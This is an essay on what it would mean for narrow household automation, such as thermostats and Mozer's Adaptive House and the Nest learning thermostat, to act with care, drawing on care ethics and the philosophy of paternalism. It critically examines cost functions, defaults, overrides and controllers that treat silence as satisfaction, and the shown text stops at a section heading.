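# What it would mean for a narrow household automation system to act with care

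## What care could mean for a device that runs part of a home

Household automation consists of devices and programs that run part of a home without constant attention, such as thermostats, home energy controllers, medication reminders and fall detectors. Most are narrow systems, each built for a single kind of household task. Their settings determine how warm a bedroom is, how high the energy bill is and whether a relative gets a phone call at night. Two bodies of philosophy bear on whether such a system can act with care. Care ethics starts from people's dependence on one another and judges conduct by how well people notice and meet needs. The philosophy of paternalism asks when, if ever, someone may interfere with another person's choice for that person's own good.

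### Two degrees on a winter night

Suppose a thermostat is scheduled to keep a house at 19 °C after ten on a January evening, because the household member who pays for the gas entered that temperature in October. Someone else in the household is upstairs, shivering with a fever, and would like 21 °C, but the thermostat keeps the house at 19 °C.

That outcome settles a question of cost, because two more degrees through the night would raise the bill and someone decided months ago what the extra warmth was worth. It also settles whose comfort counts, since the bill-payer sleeps well at 19 and the patient does not, and who has authority over the heating. The control app is on the bill-payer's phone, so the patient has to get out of bed, go down to the hallway and turn the dial, if nobody has locked it. No one in the house made a decision about the illness, so the October setting stayed in effect.

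Four engineering terms describe where such decisions are made. A *setpoint* is the temperature or level that a controller tries to hold. A basic thermostat switches the boiler on when the air temperature falls a little below the setpoint and off when it rises a little above. It measures the temperature in one spot, often a hallway, so when it reads 19 degrees, the bedroom may be warmer or colder.

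An *override* is a person's manual change to what the system has set. Designers decide how long it lasts. On many thermostats an override expires at the next scheduled change, so someone who turns the dial up at nine may find the room cooling again at ten. Designers can also build in a *lockout*, a period in which the system blocks overrides.

A *default* is the value a device uses when nobody has chosen another. Many people never open the settings menu, so their devices run on the manufacturer's defaults. Besides temperature, defaults cover how long an override lasts and who receives an alert.

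A *cost function* is the formula that a more elaborate controller minimises. The designer gives a weight to each thing the controller should avoid, such as spending money or leaving people cold, and the controller looks for the course of action with the lowest total. Increasing the weight on cold enough can move the lowest total from 19 °C to 21 °C. The designer makes the value judgment by choosing the weights, and the controller does the same arithmetic whatever they are. It takes no account of anything the designer left out of the formula, such as a fever.

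### Care as something people do

Care ethics took shape in the early 1980s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, its founders accused established moral theories of male bias and offered a "voice of care" as an alternative to thinking in terms of justice and rights. Critics have since called the approach parochial and ambiguous. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) quotes the philosopher Stephanie Collins's list of common ground in the care ethics literature. One item on the list is that responsibilities come directly from relationships between particular people, rather than from abstract rules. This is hard to apply to a machine like a thermostat, which only follows rules.

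The most useful account for judging devices comes from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who developed its core with Berenice Fisher. *Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), an excerpt from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, gives their definition of care as a human activity that includes everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" so that they can live in it as well as possible. The definition is deliberately wide enough to cover care for objects and the environment as well as for people, so a repairer mending a broken appliance is giving care. Keeping a house warm also counts as care. Producing goods, pursuing pleasure, fulfilling a desire and marketing a new product generally do not.

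Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases. *Caring about* is noticing a need and judging that someone should meet it. *Taking care of* (*caring for* in later versions) is accepting responsibility for the need and working out a response. *Care-giving* is the direct work of meeting it. *Care-receiving* is the response of the person or thing cared for. Tronto's running example is people weakened by AIDS. Somebody had to realise that a person who could barely walk would have trouble shopping and eating. Agencies such as Project Open Hand then took responsibility for that need, which meant securing food, coordinating volunteers and raising money. The volunteers delivered the meals, and only the people eating them could show whether the meals had met the need.

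Each phase demands its own moral quality. In *Care*, a short essay for a French festival of ideas, Tronto (2013) names these as attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Tronto insists that competence is a moral category too, though it may look purely technical. Someone who notices that a neighbour is cold, promises to help and then fits a heater that fails has not cared well, even with good intentions. Tronto later added a fifth phase, *caring with*, which concerns the conditions that surround the other four. In *The Capacity to Care*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise this phase as meaning that everyone involved, including those who receive care, should be able to take part in deciding what care people need and how to provide it.

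The phases matter for devices because different people can carry them out, and problems arise when one person hands over to another. Tronto observes that in bureaucracies, the people who decide how to meet a need are often far from where it is met, and the care suffers. The engineer who picks a thermostat's default setting is in that position, and so, to a lesser degree, is the relative who buys the thermostat. Tronto counts giving money as taking care of someone, not as care-giving, because somebody else must still do the work of meeting the need. A daughter who buys her father a heating controller has accepted some responsibility, but someone still has to install it, explain it to him and check in winter whether he is warm.

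Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education and another founder of the tradition, instead emphasizes the quality of attention that one person gives another. In *Caring in education*, she describes this attention as receptive, meaning that the carer takes in the other person's feelings and whatever that person is struggling to express. It goes beyond diagnosis, which would only measure the person against "some pre-established ideal". The carer's energy then begins to move towards the other person's needs and wants, which the carer must consider but doesn't have to approve of in every case. An ordinary thermostat does badly by this standard, because its only form of attention is comparing a reading with a setpoint, which is a pre-established ideal.

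Noddings also holds that one person stands in a caring relation to another if and only if the first cares for the second and the second recognises it. The philosopher Eva Kittay agrees that actions which the other person does not take up as care "are not yet care". This would rule out much of what a good heating system does, since a sleeping person is not meant to notice it. Bennett argues that the condition is a mistake because it leaves carers to interpret responses that could take almost any form, and because it ends the discussion of an action that may have been caring though imperfect. Bennett reads Tronto as holding a looser view, in which the receiver's response is the best evidence of whether care met the need, but someone else who is well placed can judge when the receiver cannot respond. Care then comes in degrees, which suits household devices much better, because a controller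 can meet a need partly, or meet it for one resident and not for another.

### Needs, preferences and the pull towards paternalism

Care depends on telling a need from a preference. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) defines a need as whatever a person must have to reach even a minimal level of well-being. A preference is what someone would choose. The patient upstairs may need a warmer room while the person paying the bill prefers a cooler one. One person's needs and preferences can also conflict. Someone with bronchitis and an overdue bill may keep the heating at 16 °C, and a system that learns from the thermostat setting will record that they like cold rooms.

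Most commercial devices learn about preferences because they can record dial turns, taps and ratings. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) warns against a similar practice in hospitals and care homes, where managers measure "customer satisfaction". A satisfied customer may not have received adequate care. Treating people as customers assumes they are rational, autonomous and informed enough to choose, and people who need care often aren't. She also notes that surveys of patients' satisfaction with nursing accept answers only from the patient, though a family member may have seen as much or more. A thermostat that learns from overrides is similarly limited, since it gets information only from whoever touches the dial.

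If a device is designed to serve needs and disregard preferences, somebody still has to say what the needs are, and Tronto considers this among the foremost political struggles in any account of care. People usually know their own needs, but sometimes they lack expertise that a professional has, and the professional may have an agenda. Needs also change as techniques and people change. Tronto concludes that an institution that presumes needs are fixed is likely to be mistaken and to do harm in trying to meet them. She asks for an explicit place within the institution where people can argue over what the needs are. Few homes have such a place for decisions about heating, and even fewer heating controllers provide one.

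Tronto treats paternalism as a danger internal to care, in which care-givers come to assume that they know what care-receivers need better than the care-receivers do. The general philosophical definition is slightly wider. A acts paternalistically towards B when A interferes with B's choice, without B's consent, for B's own good. All three conditions must hold. If a resident has asked the system to cap the heating at 20 °C and to ignore any later change of mind, the cap is not paternalistic, because the resident consented to it. If a landlord caps the heating to save themselves money, the cap may be unjust, but it is not paternalistic, because it is not meant for the tenant's good. The same is true when a utility restrains heating or cooling to protect the grid.

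Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only where the person may not be acting knowingly or voluntarily. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which says one may seize a man who is about to step on to an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Some writers use "soft" and "hard" for a different distinction, between gentle methods, such as a well-chosen default, and coercion. Suppose the heating has been off for two days and the bedroom is at 13 °C. A controller that sounds an alert and asks whether to leave the heating off is checking for a mistake, which soft paternalism permits. Turning the heating back on after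 the resident has answered "leave it off" would be hard paternalism.

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas named the problem "technology paternalism" in a 2006 paper on computers embedded in everyday objects. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, quote their definition, under which machines are paternalistic when they act on their own, outside anyone's control, and their owners have no way to overrule them. Spiekermann and Pallas argue that people should keep a "right for the last word" over their machines. That right is a good test for a locked dial, but the definition has two gaps when applied to homes. It leaves out motive, so it covers any machine that nobody can overrule, including one that serves only its maker. It also protects only owners, which excludes a tenant, a lodger or a parent whose son bought the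 system, and these people can still be left cold when the owner has full control of the thermostat.

Kinder and colleagues raise a further difficulty from fieldwork in British road maintenance and construction. They ask whether a workplace was paternalistic before the technology arrived, in which case the technology may only enforce existing rules. They also found that control did not run only from managers to workers, since both groups appealed to health and safety to advance their own aims. Managers could see a satellite tracker in a van as a safety measure, while drivers could see it as an instrument of control, a toy or a status symbol. Households differ from building firms, but families argued over the heating long before they had app-based controllers, so it would be careless to blame the device for every inequality in its settings.

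The term has since spread beyond academic journals. *Technology Paternalism* (Tangens, 2024) is the speech given when the German digital-rights group Digitalcourage presented one of its mocking BigBrotherAwards to the whole trend. Its first example is an electric kettle that beeps when someone switches it on, changes the temperature, lifts it or puts it back, and that can't be muted. But the type Tangens calls really dangerous is convenient and inconspicuous, and works so smoothly that people stop asking how. The speech is a polemic, not a study, but it shows a gap in the definition by overruling, since a person can have the full right to overrule a device and never learn that there was anything to overrule.

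### Who does the caring

"Acting with care" can mean three different things when applied to a device. It can mean that the device itself cares, that it carries out the care of the people who build and run it, or that it supports care between people, as a good kitchen supports a family meal without taking part in it.

Earp and colleagues make the main objection to the idea that a device itself cares. They understand care as providing benefits in response to need without expecting direct compensation. In close human relationships, it also requires concern for the other person's well-being for its own sake, since people perform helpful acts for pay too. Engineers can program a system to benefit someone and ask for nothing back, but the system has no such concern. Its helpfulness depends on the company behind it, which may see the user chiefly as a customer. If the company changes the software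 or the payments stop, the help can stop too. Earp and colleagues contrast this with a paid nanny, who, unlike a program, may come to care about the child beyond anything the contract requires.

Tronto's texts support the same view, though less firmly. She grants that people can do caring work without a caring disposition, as when someone checks vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job. But she prefers a stricter sense of care, which requires both the activity and the disposition. She also warns against treating care as only a feeling, because that sentimentalises it and draws attention away from whether anyone's needs are met.

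A reply comes from a group of Oxford computer scientists who write about respect, a close relative of care. Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2018), in *Respectful Things*, accept that a device may never *have* respect for anyone. It can nonetheless *show* respect, by behaving as a respectful person would, and they see no functional difference between that behaviour and the behaviour of something that truly has respect. Devices already manage the opposite, they point out. People find them obtuse, annoying and intrusive, and throw them out. (The paper's examples belong to the first years of voice assistants.)

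Van Kleek and colleagues take four kinds of respect from philosophical writing on the subject:

- *Directive respect* is complying with someone's rules and requests in the spirit in which that person meant them. A thermostat shows it by holding the temperature that the resident chose.
- *Obstacle respect* is regard for someone because disregard would get in the way of one's own aims. They see it in products that treat the customer as a source of data or advertising income, where part of the good behaviour is a means to profit, and they want the maker to spell out that exchange before the device enters the home.
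- *Recognition respect* involves changing one's behaviour unprompted, out of an understanding of the other person's situation. A device might learn from observation what its owner tells to visitors and what the owner keeps private.
- *Care respect* is support for someone's well-being because that person matters in their own right. It can mean putting long-term goals ahead of short-term wishes.

Care respect is the kind of respect most likely to become paternalistic. Van Kleek and colleagues limit it by requiring a device to weigh care against the person's autonomy, with care ultimately giving way to that person's "ability to understand and influence their own circumstances". This rule is stronger than Spiekermann and Pallas's right to the last word, because it requires understanding as well as control. A heating controller that accepts every override but conceals why it lowered the temperature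 would meet their standard but not this one. Some of the paper's own suggestions also look doubtful under this rule, including devices that paraphrase upsetting messages before the user sees them or lie to help the owner save face. Rewriting someone's incoming messages makes it harder for them to understand their own circumstances.

The reply is right that a shivering person gains nothing from a thermostat with feelings and no boiler, but "no functional difference" holds only in situations the designers foresaw. Concern for another person also leads people to help in situations nobody planned for. If the child falls ill in a way the contract doesn't mention, a nanny who is fond of the child will still do something about it. The thermostat in the January house has no rule about fevers and nothing that would make up for the missing rule. For a narrow system, then, there is very little reason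 to claim that the device itself cares, on practical grounds as much as metaphysical ones.

If the device carries out other people's care, the objection that its helpfulness depends on a company's choices loses most of its force, because those choices are where we should look for care or the lack of it. But the company also has other interests. Van Kleek and colleagues ask how sure users would have to be that a device puts their needs ahead of its maker's, and suggest that this may be the greatest barrier to trust. They propose a device that offers to disconnect from the internet for a while to prove that it serves the user. The idea is ingenious, but it addresses only data leaks. It would not show whether the maker had chosen a default setting to benefit the resident or the company.

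Responsibility is harder to assign when a device learns. The maker is the obvious candidate, but has less control as the device adapts to the household. The owner taught it, yet hardly anyone could trace a given action back to a given lesson. Van Kleek and colleagues consider sharing responsibility between the two the worst outcome, because nobody ends up taking responsibility for the problem. One of their examples is a device that fails to call for help for an elderly user. Tronto had seen the same gap in institutions without smart machines. She notes that we have words for care-givers and care-receivers, but none in common use for those who should have noticed a need or those who accepted responsibility for it. She proposes "care-attentives" and "care-responsibles", because people whose roles have no name escape blame while the hands-on worker is blamed instead. With a household device,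 the blame tends to fall on the resident, who is said not to have set it up properly.

The remaining possibility is that the device supports care between people, in which case the relationships in the house take priority. *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that technology easily upsets the finely balanced social arrangements in homes. The paper draws on a survey of 120 British owners of smart devices, including thermostats, and interviews with 15 people. *Respectful Things* describes a family in a shared house who buy a device, and another tenant who tells it to stop the loud music. If the device obeys only the family, it takes away some of the tenant's equal right to the common room. It is also unclear whether a landlord's device may collect information about everyone who lives there.

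Formal care adds more layers of decision-making. *Care, Autonomy, and Technology Workshop Report* (Salem, Hertog and colleagues, 2023) summarises a day of discussion at Oxford among academics and people from the public and private sectors. In its account, state bodies choose which technologies to fund but have the least contact with the people who will live with them. Carers are closer to those people but work within what the state and their institutions allow. The people receiving care have the least influence, and some cannot choose or contest the devices at all. Participants also said that many consumer products are used for care without being covered by any medical or social-care standard. A workshop is weak evidence for how common any of this is, but it describes a system in which the people who live with the technology have the least say over it, the reverse of what Tronto's fifth phase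 would require.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, has turned Tronto's phases into a method for assessing machines in such settings. She published the method, care-centred value-sensitive design, in 2013 with hospital and nursing-home robots in mind. The assessor first describes the place, the practice (such as lifting or bathing a patient), the people who take part and the machine's intended role. The assessor then asks how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness show up in that practice, and how the machine would affect each. For example, a nurse who lifts a patient also looks at the patient, talks, and notices pain. A robot that lifts alone may be safe but remove that chance to notice, while a powered frame that the nurse wears gives her the strength and keeps her in the room. Similarly, a son who drops by each evening to light his mother's stove also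 sees how she is. An automatic boiler would heat her home without his visit, so that contact would be lost if he stopped coming.

For a narrow system, the most defensible position combines the last two meanings. The device carries out decisions that people made, and it can help or damage the relationships around it. "The thermostat acted with care" is then shorthand for a claim about those people and relationships, and evidence can support or contradict it.

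### Questions to put to any device

Tronto's phases convert readily into questions that someone could ask of a thermostat, a pill dispenser or a door sensor.

What the device can detect depends on its sensors and on how its designer categorized their readings. A motion sensor gives the same reading whether a bedroom is empty or someone is lying still in bed, so a rule that lowers the heating in unoccupied rooms can leave someone cold because they are too ill to get up. A system that infers needs only from overrides will also miss the needs of people who don't make them.

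A good answer to the question of who is responsible for the device names a person or organisation that the cared-for person can reach and that has the power to change what the device does. "The algorithm" is not an answer, and "the user" is seldom a full one, because the people who chose the weights and defaults, installed the device and pay for it may all be different and may never have spoken to each other.

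Any measure of whether a device works has to include whether it meets the need that justified installing it. A controller that cuts a gas bill by a fifth has still failed if a resident needed that gas. Participants in Salem and colleagues' workshop complained that public schemes for care technology concentrate on efficiency and savings, and that evaluation is an afterthought if it happens at all. When the person cannot report whether their need is being met, someone who knows them has to.

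Whether a device acts with care depends partly on what it does when the person objects. It might comply, ask a question, comply for an hour and then revert, refuse, or message somebody else. These are very different ways to treat a person, but product descriptions tend to call them all "user control". The right response also depends on the reason for the objection. If the person is mistaken about the facts, the device should inform them, but if their wish is settled and informed, it should obey unless there is a strong case for hard paternalism. If an objection changes nothing afterwards, the person has to repeat it every evening, when they may be tired or ill. Some people never object in a form the device can register, like the patient upstairs in January who has no app, does not want to wake anyone, and pulls up another blanket.

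## The Adaptive House: one cent for each complaint

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, filled his own home near Boulder with sensors and set it to learn how he lived. The Adaptive House, also known as the Neural Network House, ran its own lights, heating, hot water and ventilation. Mozer published the value judgment in its lighting controller, which priced a resident's discomfort at one cent for each light that someone had to adjust by hand.

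### A house that learned from its switches

*The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes the building as a former three-room school from 1905 that served the children of a mining town. A renovation in 1992 added nearly five miles of low-voltage cable. More than 75 sensors recorded conditions such as temperature, sound, motion, brightness and whether each door and window was open.

Mozer's occupancy program treated a room as occupied, even without motion, until it detected motion in an adjacent room that had been empty. The rule was meant to keep the program from treating a room as empty when someone was lying still in it. It protects a person who is asleep or ill, provided they live alone. If two people share a bedroom and one goes into the hall, the rule as Mozer states it would mark the bedroom as empty while the other person is still in bed.

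Residents used ordinary light switches and thermostats, and the system learned from each adjustment. Mozer chose this design because he believed people do not want to program their homes. Many struggled even to program a thermostat to hold different temperatures at different hours, and hiring a technician to update a home's program was expensive and inconvenient. *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, a later set of slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, retells a trade magazine's story about a man in Idaho who kept pressing the "all off" button on his lighting system by mistake. He called the installers, who changed the system so that he had to press the button twice.

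Leaving the existing controls in place was considerate as well as convenient. A guest or a child could correct the Adaptive House without an account or a password, whereas the patient in the January house had to deal with an app on someone else's phone. The drawback is that a switch records only that someone wanted more light, not why they wanted it or how much it bothered them to get up.

### Discomfort plus energy

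Mozer named the control system ACHE, for "adaptive control of home environments". It had two objectives, to anticipate what residents needed and to save energy, and either would have been simple on its own. A controller that cared only about comfort could hold the house at 70 °F (21 °C) all day, and one that cared only about energy could switch everything off. To pursue both, ACHE looked for the decisions that minimised this cost function:

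J(t₀) = E [ lim(κ→∞) (1/κ) Σ ( d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ) ], summing from t = t₀ + 1 to t₀ + κ

Time is divided into intervals, and t₀ is the present one. In each later interval t, xₜ is the state of the house, including any manual adjustments, and uₜ is the controller's decision, such as switching on a lamp. The discomfort cost of the state is d(xₜ), and the energy cost of the decision is e(uₜ). Adding both costs over κ intervals and dividing by κ gives the average cost per interval, which becomes a long-run average as κ grows without limit. E is the expected value, used because the controller has to work with probabilities about where people will be and what they will want.

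A long-run average sets no limit on how uncomfortable a single evening can be, because enough small savings at other times can offset it. The discomfort term is also the same for every resident, so an adjustment by someone who finds walking painful counts as much as one by someone sitting next to the switch.

The two terms must be in the same unit to be added, and Mozer chose dollars. The utility company sets the price of energy, but discomfort has no set price, so Mozer describes two ways of choosing one. The first estimates how much productive work a person loses when the system ignores their wishes. The second adjusts the dollar value of discomfort over several months according to how much the residents are willing to pay for gas and electricity.

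### How the lighting controller learned

The house had 22 banks of lights, each with 16 levels of brightness. A lighting controller has to react within a fraction of a second, but if it makes several decisions every second, it is hard to trace a complaint ten minutes later to any one of them. Mozer therefore had it decide only when something happened, such as a person entering a room or the daylight changing. Everything between two such events counted as a single interval, so the controller could trace a complaint to the decision that opened it.

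The equipment responded too slowly for the system to wait until someone had entered a room, so a neural network estimated four times a second which rooms would become occupied within the next two seconds. It used recent motion, sound and door movements, along with the time of day.

The controller chose a brightness using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It kept an estimate of what each setting would cost in each kind of situation, and usually picked the cheapest. It then moved that estimate part of the way towards the actual cost, based on the electricity used and any manual adjustments. In general, Q-learning also has to account for how a decision now affects later costs. A lamp comes close to a simpler case in the slides by Mozer and colleagues, in which a decision has no long-term consequences because the next one completely undoes it.

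When someone first walks into a dark bedroom, the controller leaves the light off because it initially assumes that the resident has no preference about lighting. If the resident turns the light on, the controller immediately learns that darkness costs more than some level of light, even though it hasn't tried any level yet. On the next visit it tries the dimmest level. If the resident turns that up, it tries a brighter one the time after, and within three or four visits it finds the lowest brightness the resident accepts.

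At each decision, the controller had a 5% chance of choosing the next cheaper setting instead of the one it rated best, to see whether the resident complained. Mozer calls this "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody touched the switch, the controller lowered its estimate of what the dimmer light cost, and after enough trials without a complaint, the dimmer light became the normal setting. Someone who entered rooms ten times in an evening would face a test about every second evening.

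### What one cent buys

The controller's costs included electricity at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and one cent for each device that a resident adjusted by hand. They also included a charge for wrongly predicting where someone was going, whether the controller left off a light that should have been on or lit a room that nobody entered. That charge is a tenth of a cent per device in the slides and one cent in Mozer's papers.

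The price of a complaint strongly affects when the controller should turn on the lights. In a simplified example, running a 100-watt bank of lights for an hour uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.72 cents. Leaving the lights off uses no electricity but risks a complaint costing one cent. If the chance of a complaint is 50%, the expected discomfort cost is half a cent, so leaving them off is cheaper. The controller should turn them on only when the chance of a complaint exceeds 72%. If each complaint cost ten cents, the threshold would be 7.2%.

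The example leaves out dimming and wrong guesses, and it treats the electricity as saved even when the resident complains. People actually complain by turning the light on, which uses the electricity anyway. Allowing for that lowers the thresholds to about 42% and 6.7%. With or without this correction, changing one number turns a house that leaves people in the dark unless they are quite likely to object into one that lights the room on a slight chance that they will, even though the sensors, learning method and resident stay the same. Mozer made the moral choice of how much electricity a person's inconvenience is worth when he set the price of a complaint at one cent.

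One cent is a plausible figure for a healthy adult at home in the evening, who only has to reach for a switch. It is much too low for someone with bad knees who has just sat down across the room. The controller could not tell these people apart and applied the same figure to both.

### Silence counted as satisfaction

Raising the price helps only people who complain. The controller estimates the chance of a complaint from past adjustments, so for someone who never touches a switch, the expected cost of discomfort falls towards zero, even at ten cents per complaint. Because the controller also starts by assuming that nobody has a preference, a guest too shy to touch the lights could spend the evening in the dark, and the formula would register no discomfort. Mozer writes that a manual adjustment shows that a need "has not been satisfied", which is reasonable. The controller also relies on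 the much weaker inference that no adjustment means no unmet need.

People leave controls alone for many reasons. *Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) reports an experiment with default temperatures in 566 dormitory rooms at the University of Delaware. Residents tended to stay with the default, partly because changing it repeatedly took effort and partly out of concern for other people's comfort. Some kept it because they did not believe they could change the thermostat. A controller that learned from those rooms would have recorded all of these residents as satisfied.

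Small changes may be especially likely to pass without protest. In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, researchers lowered the default on office thermostats over six weeks in winter. Chosen settings fell by an average of 0.38 °C for each 1 °C cut in the default, and a one-degree cut lowered them more than a two-degree cut. Workers who had often adjusted their thermostats beforehand were less affected. The study covered office heating rather than home lighting, but ACHE's tests also moved one small step at a time, and the people most likely to stop them were those who already used the controls often.

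Engineers still read silence this way. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) presents a heating and cooling controller that learns from feedback. The paper treats a low number of manual overrides as a sign that the controller has adapted to people's needs. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested two advanced controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. The controllers cut energy use by 22% and 20% compared with the existing one. The occupants reported on comfort only when they felt uncomfortable, and made three reports. This is a good result if they reported discomfort every time they felt it, but the count alone doesn't show whether they did.

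Asking people would partly solve the problem, though it would bring back the interface that Mozer wanted to avoid. A controller could prompt people after a test to say whether the dimmer light was all right, or it could stop testing in rooms where nobody has ever used the switch, since a lack of complaints there carries almost no information.

### Living with it

The published results for the lighting controller cover 24 days. Partway through, the team fixed a programming error, and Mozer reported that energy and discomfort costs then settled at a low level. The later slides give about three months of data, covering only 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., and include the conclusion that ACHE was "on balance a win". In CU Connections' *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, Mozer recalls that the system stayed in use until a lightning storm destroyed most of its electronics. In the same interview, he rates its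 heating control well above that of the Nest, a commercial learning thermostat that appeared about two decades later.

All of this evidence comes from one inhabitant, who was also the designer. Mozer knew that a dim light might be a test and that pressing the switch would teach the system something. He could also tell a bad decision from a bug, and he could fix the bugs. A lodger would have known none of this. Living with the system still gave better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, and according to the slides, daily experience forced the team to solve problems such as making the house work well from the first day. But it is evidence only about whether the controller could learn the habits of a willing expert. Designers have continued to test such systems on themselves. The University of Texas at Austin's *lightlearn published in building environment* announces a 2018 lighting controller,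 also based on trial-and-error learning, that its developers tested in their own offices.

Mozer also noticed that the house was changing his behavior. When he was out later than usual, he felt he should go home because the house was expecting him. The heating system predicted his return from his past movements and warmed the rooms in time, so staying out meant wasting gas on an empty house. The slides list "mutual adaptation" among the project's lessons. Mozer found the pressure mild and rather funny, but it weakens the evidence the system learns from. If a resident starts keeping regular hours to suit the heating, the predictions improve, and it looks as if the system has learned more about what the resident wants. The lighting tests could have the same problem, since someone who gets used to a dimmer room stops correcting it.

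The house could also broadcast messages to its residents through speakers in its rooms, including one announcing that somebody had been in the bathroom for a long time. Mozer and colleagues present the bathroom sensor as an example of giving residents information to help them make decisions, along with telling them what turning up the thermostat would cost. A man who lives alone may well find the bathroom message useful. When he has guests, everyone within earshot hears it, and the person in the bathroom would probably prefer to keep that information private.

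### A price for being cold

For heating, the discomfort cost depended on temperature rather than the number of adjustments. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier call this cost "misery" in *The Neurothermostat* (1997). Their controller predicts when the resident will be home and how quickly the house will warm or cool. It compares possible sequences of furnace decisions over the next two hours, carries out the first step of the cheapest sequence, and repeats the process ten minutes later.

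Misery is zero when the house is empty or the temperature is within one degree of the setpoint, which was 22.5 °C. Beyond that margin it rises with the square of the difference, so being four degrees outside the margin counts sixteen times as much as being one degree outside. To convert misery into dollars, the researchers asked how many hours of work a person would lose from a full day in a house 5 °C colder than they wanted, and multiplied that by the person's hourly pay. They used pay of 28 dollars an hour and a loss of one to three hours.

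They call this a natural and intuitive way to set the price, and it may be for a professor working at home, but it ties the value of warmth to earnings. A resident on seven dollars an hour would get a quarter of the weight for the same cold, and a pensioner or a child with no wages would get none. For a household without earnings, the cheapest policy would be to leave the furnace off, however cold it was. Nobody proposed running a pensioner's heating like this, and the other method would avoid that result by using what residents are willing to pay. It would still favour people with money, because a poor household may be unwilling to pay for heat it badly needs.

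The researchers tested the heating controller in simulation, using eight months of records of when the house's single resident was in. With the lowest value for lost work, its average daily cost was $6.77, compared with $7.85 for holding a constant temperature and $8.12 for a thermostat on a timer. These figures combine the costs of gas and misery without showing how much each contributed. Mozer and colleagues warn against reading the differences as savings on heating, and point out that anyone who wanted only to spend less could shut off the furnace. The simulated resident's preferences also followed the misery formula exactly, so the test could not show whether the formula described how a real person feels in a cold room.

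### When errors are trivial to correct

Mozer defends letting a house guess on the grounds that its errors are trivial to correct. If the light is wrong, the resident presses the switch. The controller never locked anyone out, so it passes the test of the "right for the last word", and a wrong guess about a living-room lamp takes a few seconds to fix. There is some evidence that people value this kind of control in itself. officeinsight's *Research Design Connections* summarises an experiment in virtual offices by Mahmoudzadeh, Afacan and Adi, which found participants significantly less satisfied with fully automated lighting than with ordinary switches. An interactive system that gave them a perception of control satisfied them as well as the switches did.

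The defence works for that lamp because the resident can see the error, reach the switch and get light immediately, and nothing bad happens in the meantime. But if the controller tests a dimmer setting just as someone starts down the stairs, the person may fall before they can correct it. Designers could exempt stairs and bathrooms from tests, or charge far more than a cent for an error there.

Heating is too slow to correct. Given the researchers' figures for the schoolhouse and its furnace, and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, warming the house from 18 °C to 22.5 °C would take nearly an hour at full power. A healthy person can put on a sweater and wait. A frail person who has come home to a cold house, or who has only just noticed the cold after sitting still for hours, can turn the dial but still has to get through the next hour.

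## The Nest thermostat: guessing what people want from how they turn a dial

The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in October 2011, made the kind of guesses in strangers' homes that Mozer's system had made in his own. Nest Labs, the Californian company behind it, charged 249 dollars when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost 30 to 40. Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013) describes it as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Unlike Mozer, Nest put no price on a complaint in its papers, but its engineers made comparable judgments when they decided which turns of the dial the software should record and what it should infer when nobody touched the dial.

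### From dial turns to a schedule

A programmable thermostat saves energy only if someone programs it, and many people never do. Others enter a schedule once and then, when their routine changes, press "hold", which keeps one temperature until somebody cancels it. Nest's Auto-Schedule feature builds a schedule from the adjustments people make anyway. The schedule starts empty, and the software treats each turn of the dial as evidence of the temperature somebody wants at that time on that day of the week. The thermostat has a first schedule after about a week and keeps revising it. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), which describes a redesign of the feature, gives the example of a customer who wanted 72 °F (22 °C) at nine in the morning in December and some weeks later kept turning the dial to 69 °F. The original software would have missed the change, while the new version moved the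 nine o'clock setpoint to 69.

Nest Labs became cautious after trials before the launch. When its engineers assumed that people wanted to save energy and lowered the temperature to a setting nobody in the house had ever chosen, users were unhappy. When the thermostat came with a ready-made schedule, people over-adjusted it and wasted more energy than if it had come with none. Nest Labs concluded that Auto-Schedule should not choose a temperature the customer had not selected, which is close to what Van Kleek and colleagues call directive respect.

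The rule still leaves room for judgment. Like Mozer's lighting controller, the redesigned software treats a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction. It also gives more weight than the original version did to adjustments that save energy, though the company says the software will not resist people who prefer more comfortable settings. If someone turns the heating down at the end of the month because they have run out of money, the software may keep turning it down after payday.

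A second feature, Auto-Away, relies on a motion sensor in the wall unit. If it detects no movement for about two hours, the thermostat treats the home as empty and switches to an energy-saving temperature the user has chosen. Mozer's house had sensors in its rooms, but the Nest of this period had only the one on the wall, so it could treat the home as empty while someone was ill in bed.

The company reports that, in simulation, the redesigned schedule cut cooling by 23.1% and heating by 19.5%, both about six percentage points more than the original version. The baseline was a thermostat held day and night at the user's 90th percentile temperature, which in winter is close to the warmest setting that person normally chose. Few people heat a house like that, so savings compared with their real habits would probably be smaller.

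Nest Labs also ran a six-week trial in which it told all participants to expect new software but left half of them on the old version. Those with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often, which the company took to mean that the schedules fitted better. In a survey afterwards, 46% of them preferred the new version, as did 36% of the people who had never received it. Tronto's doubts about satisfaction surveys therefore apply here with some force.

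### A degree and a half in three weeks

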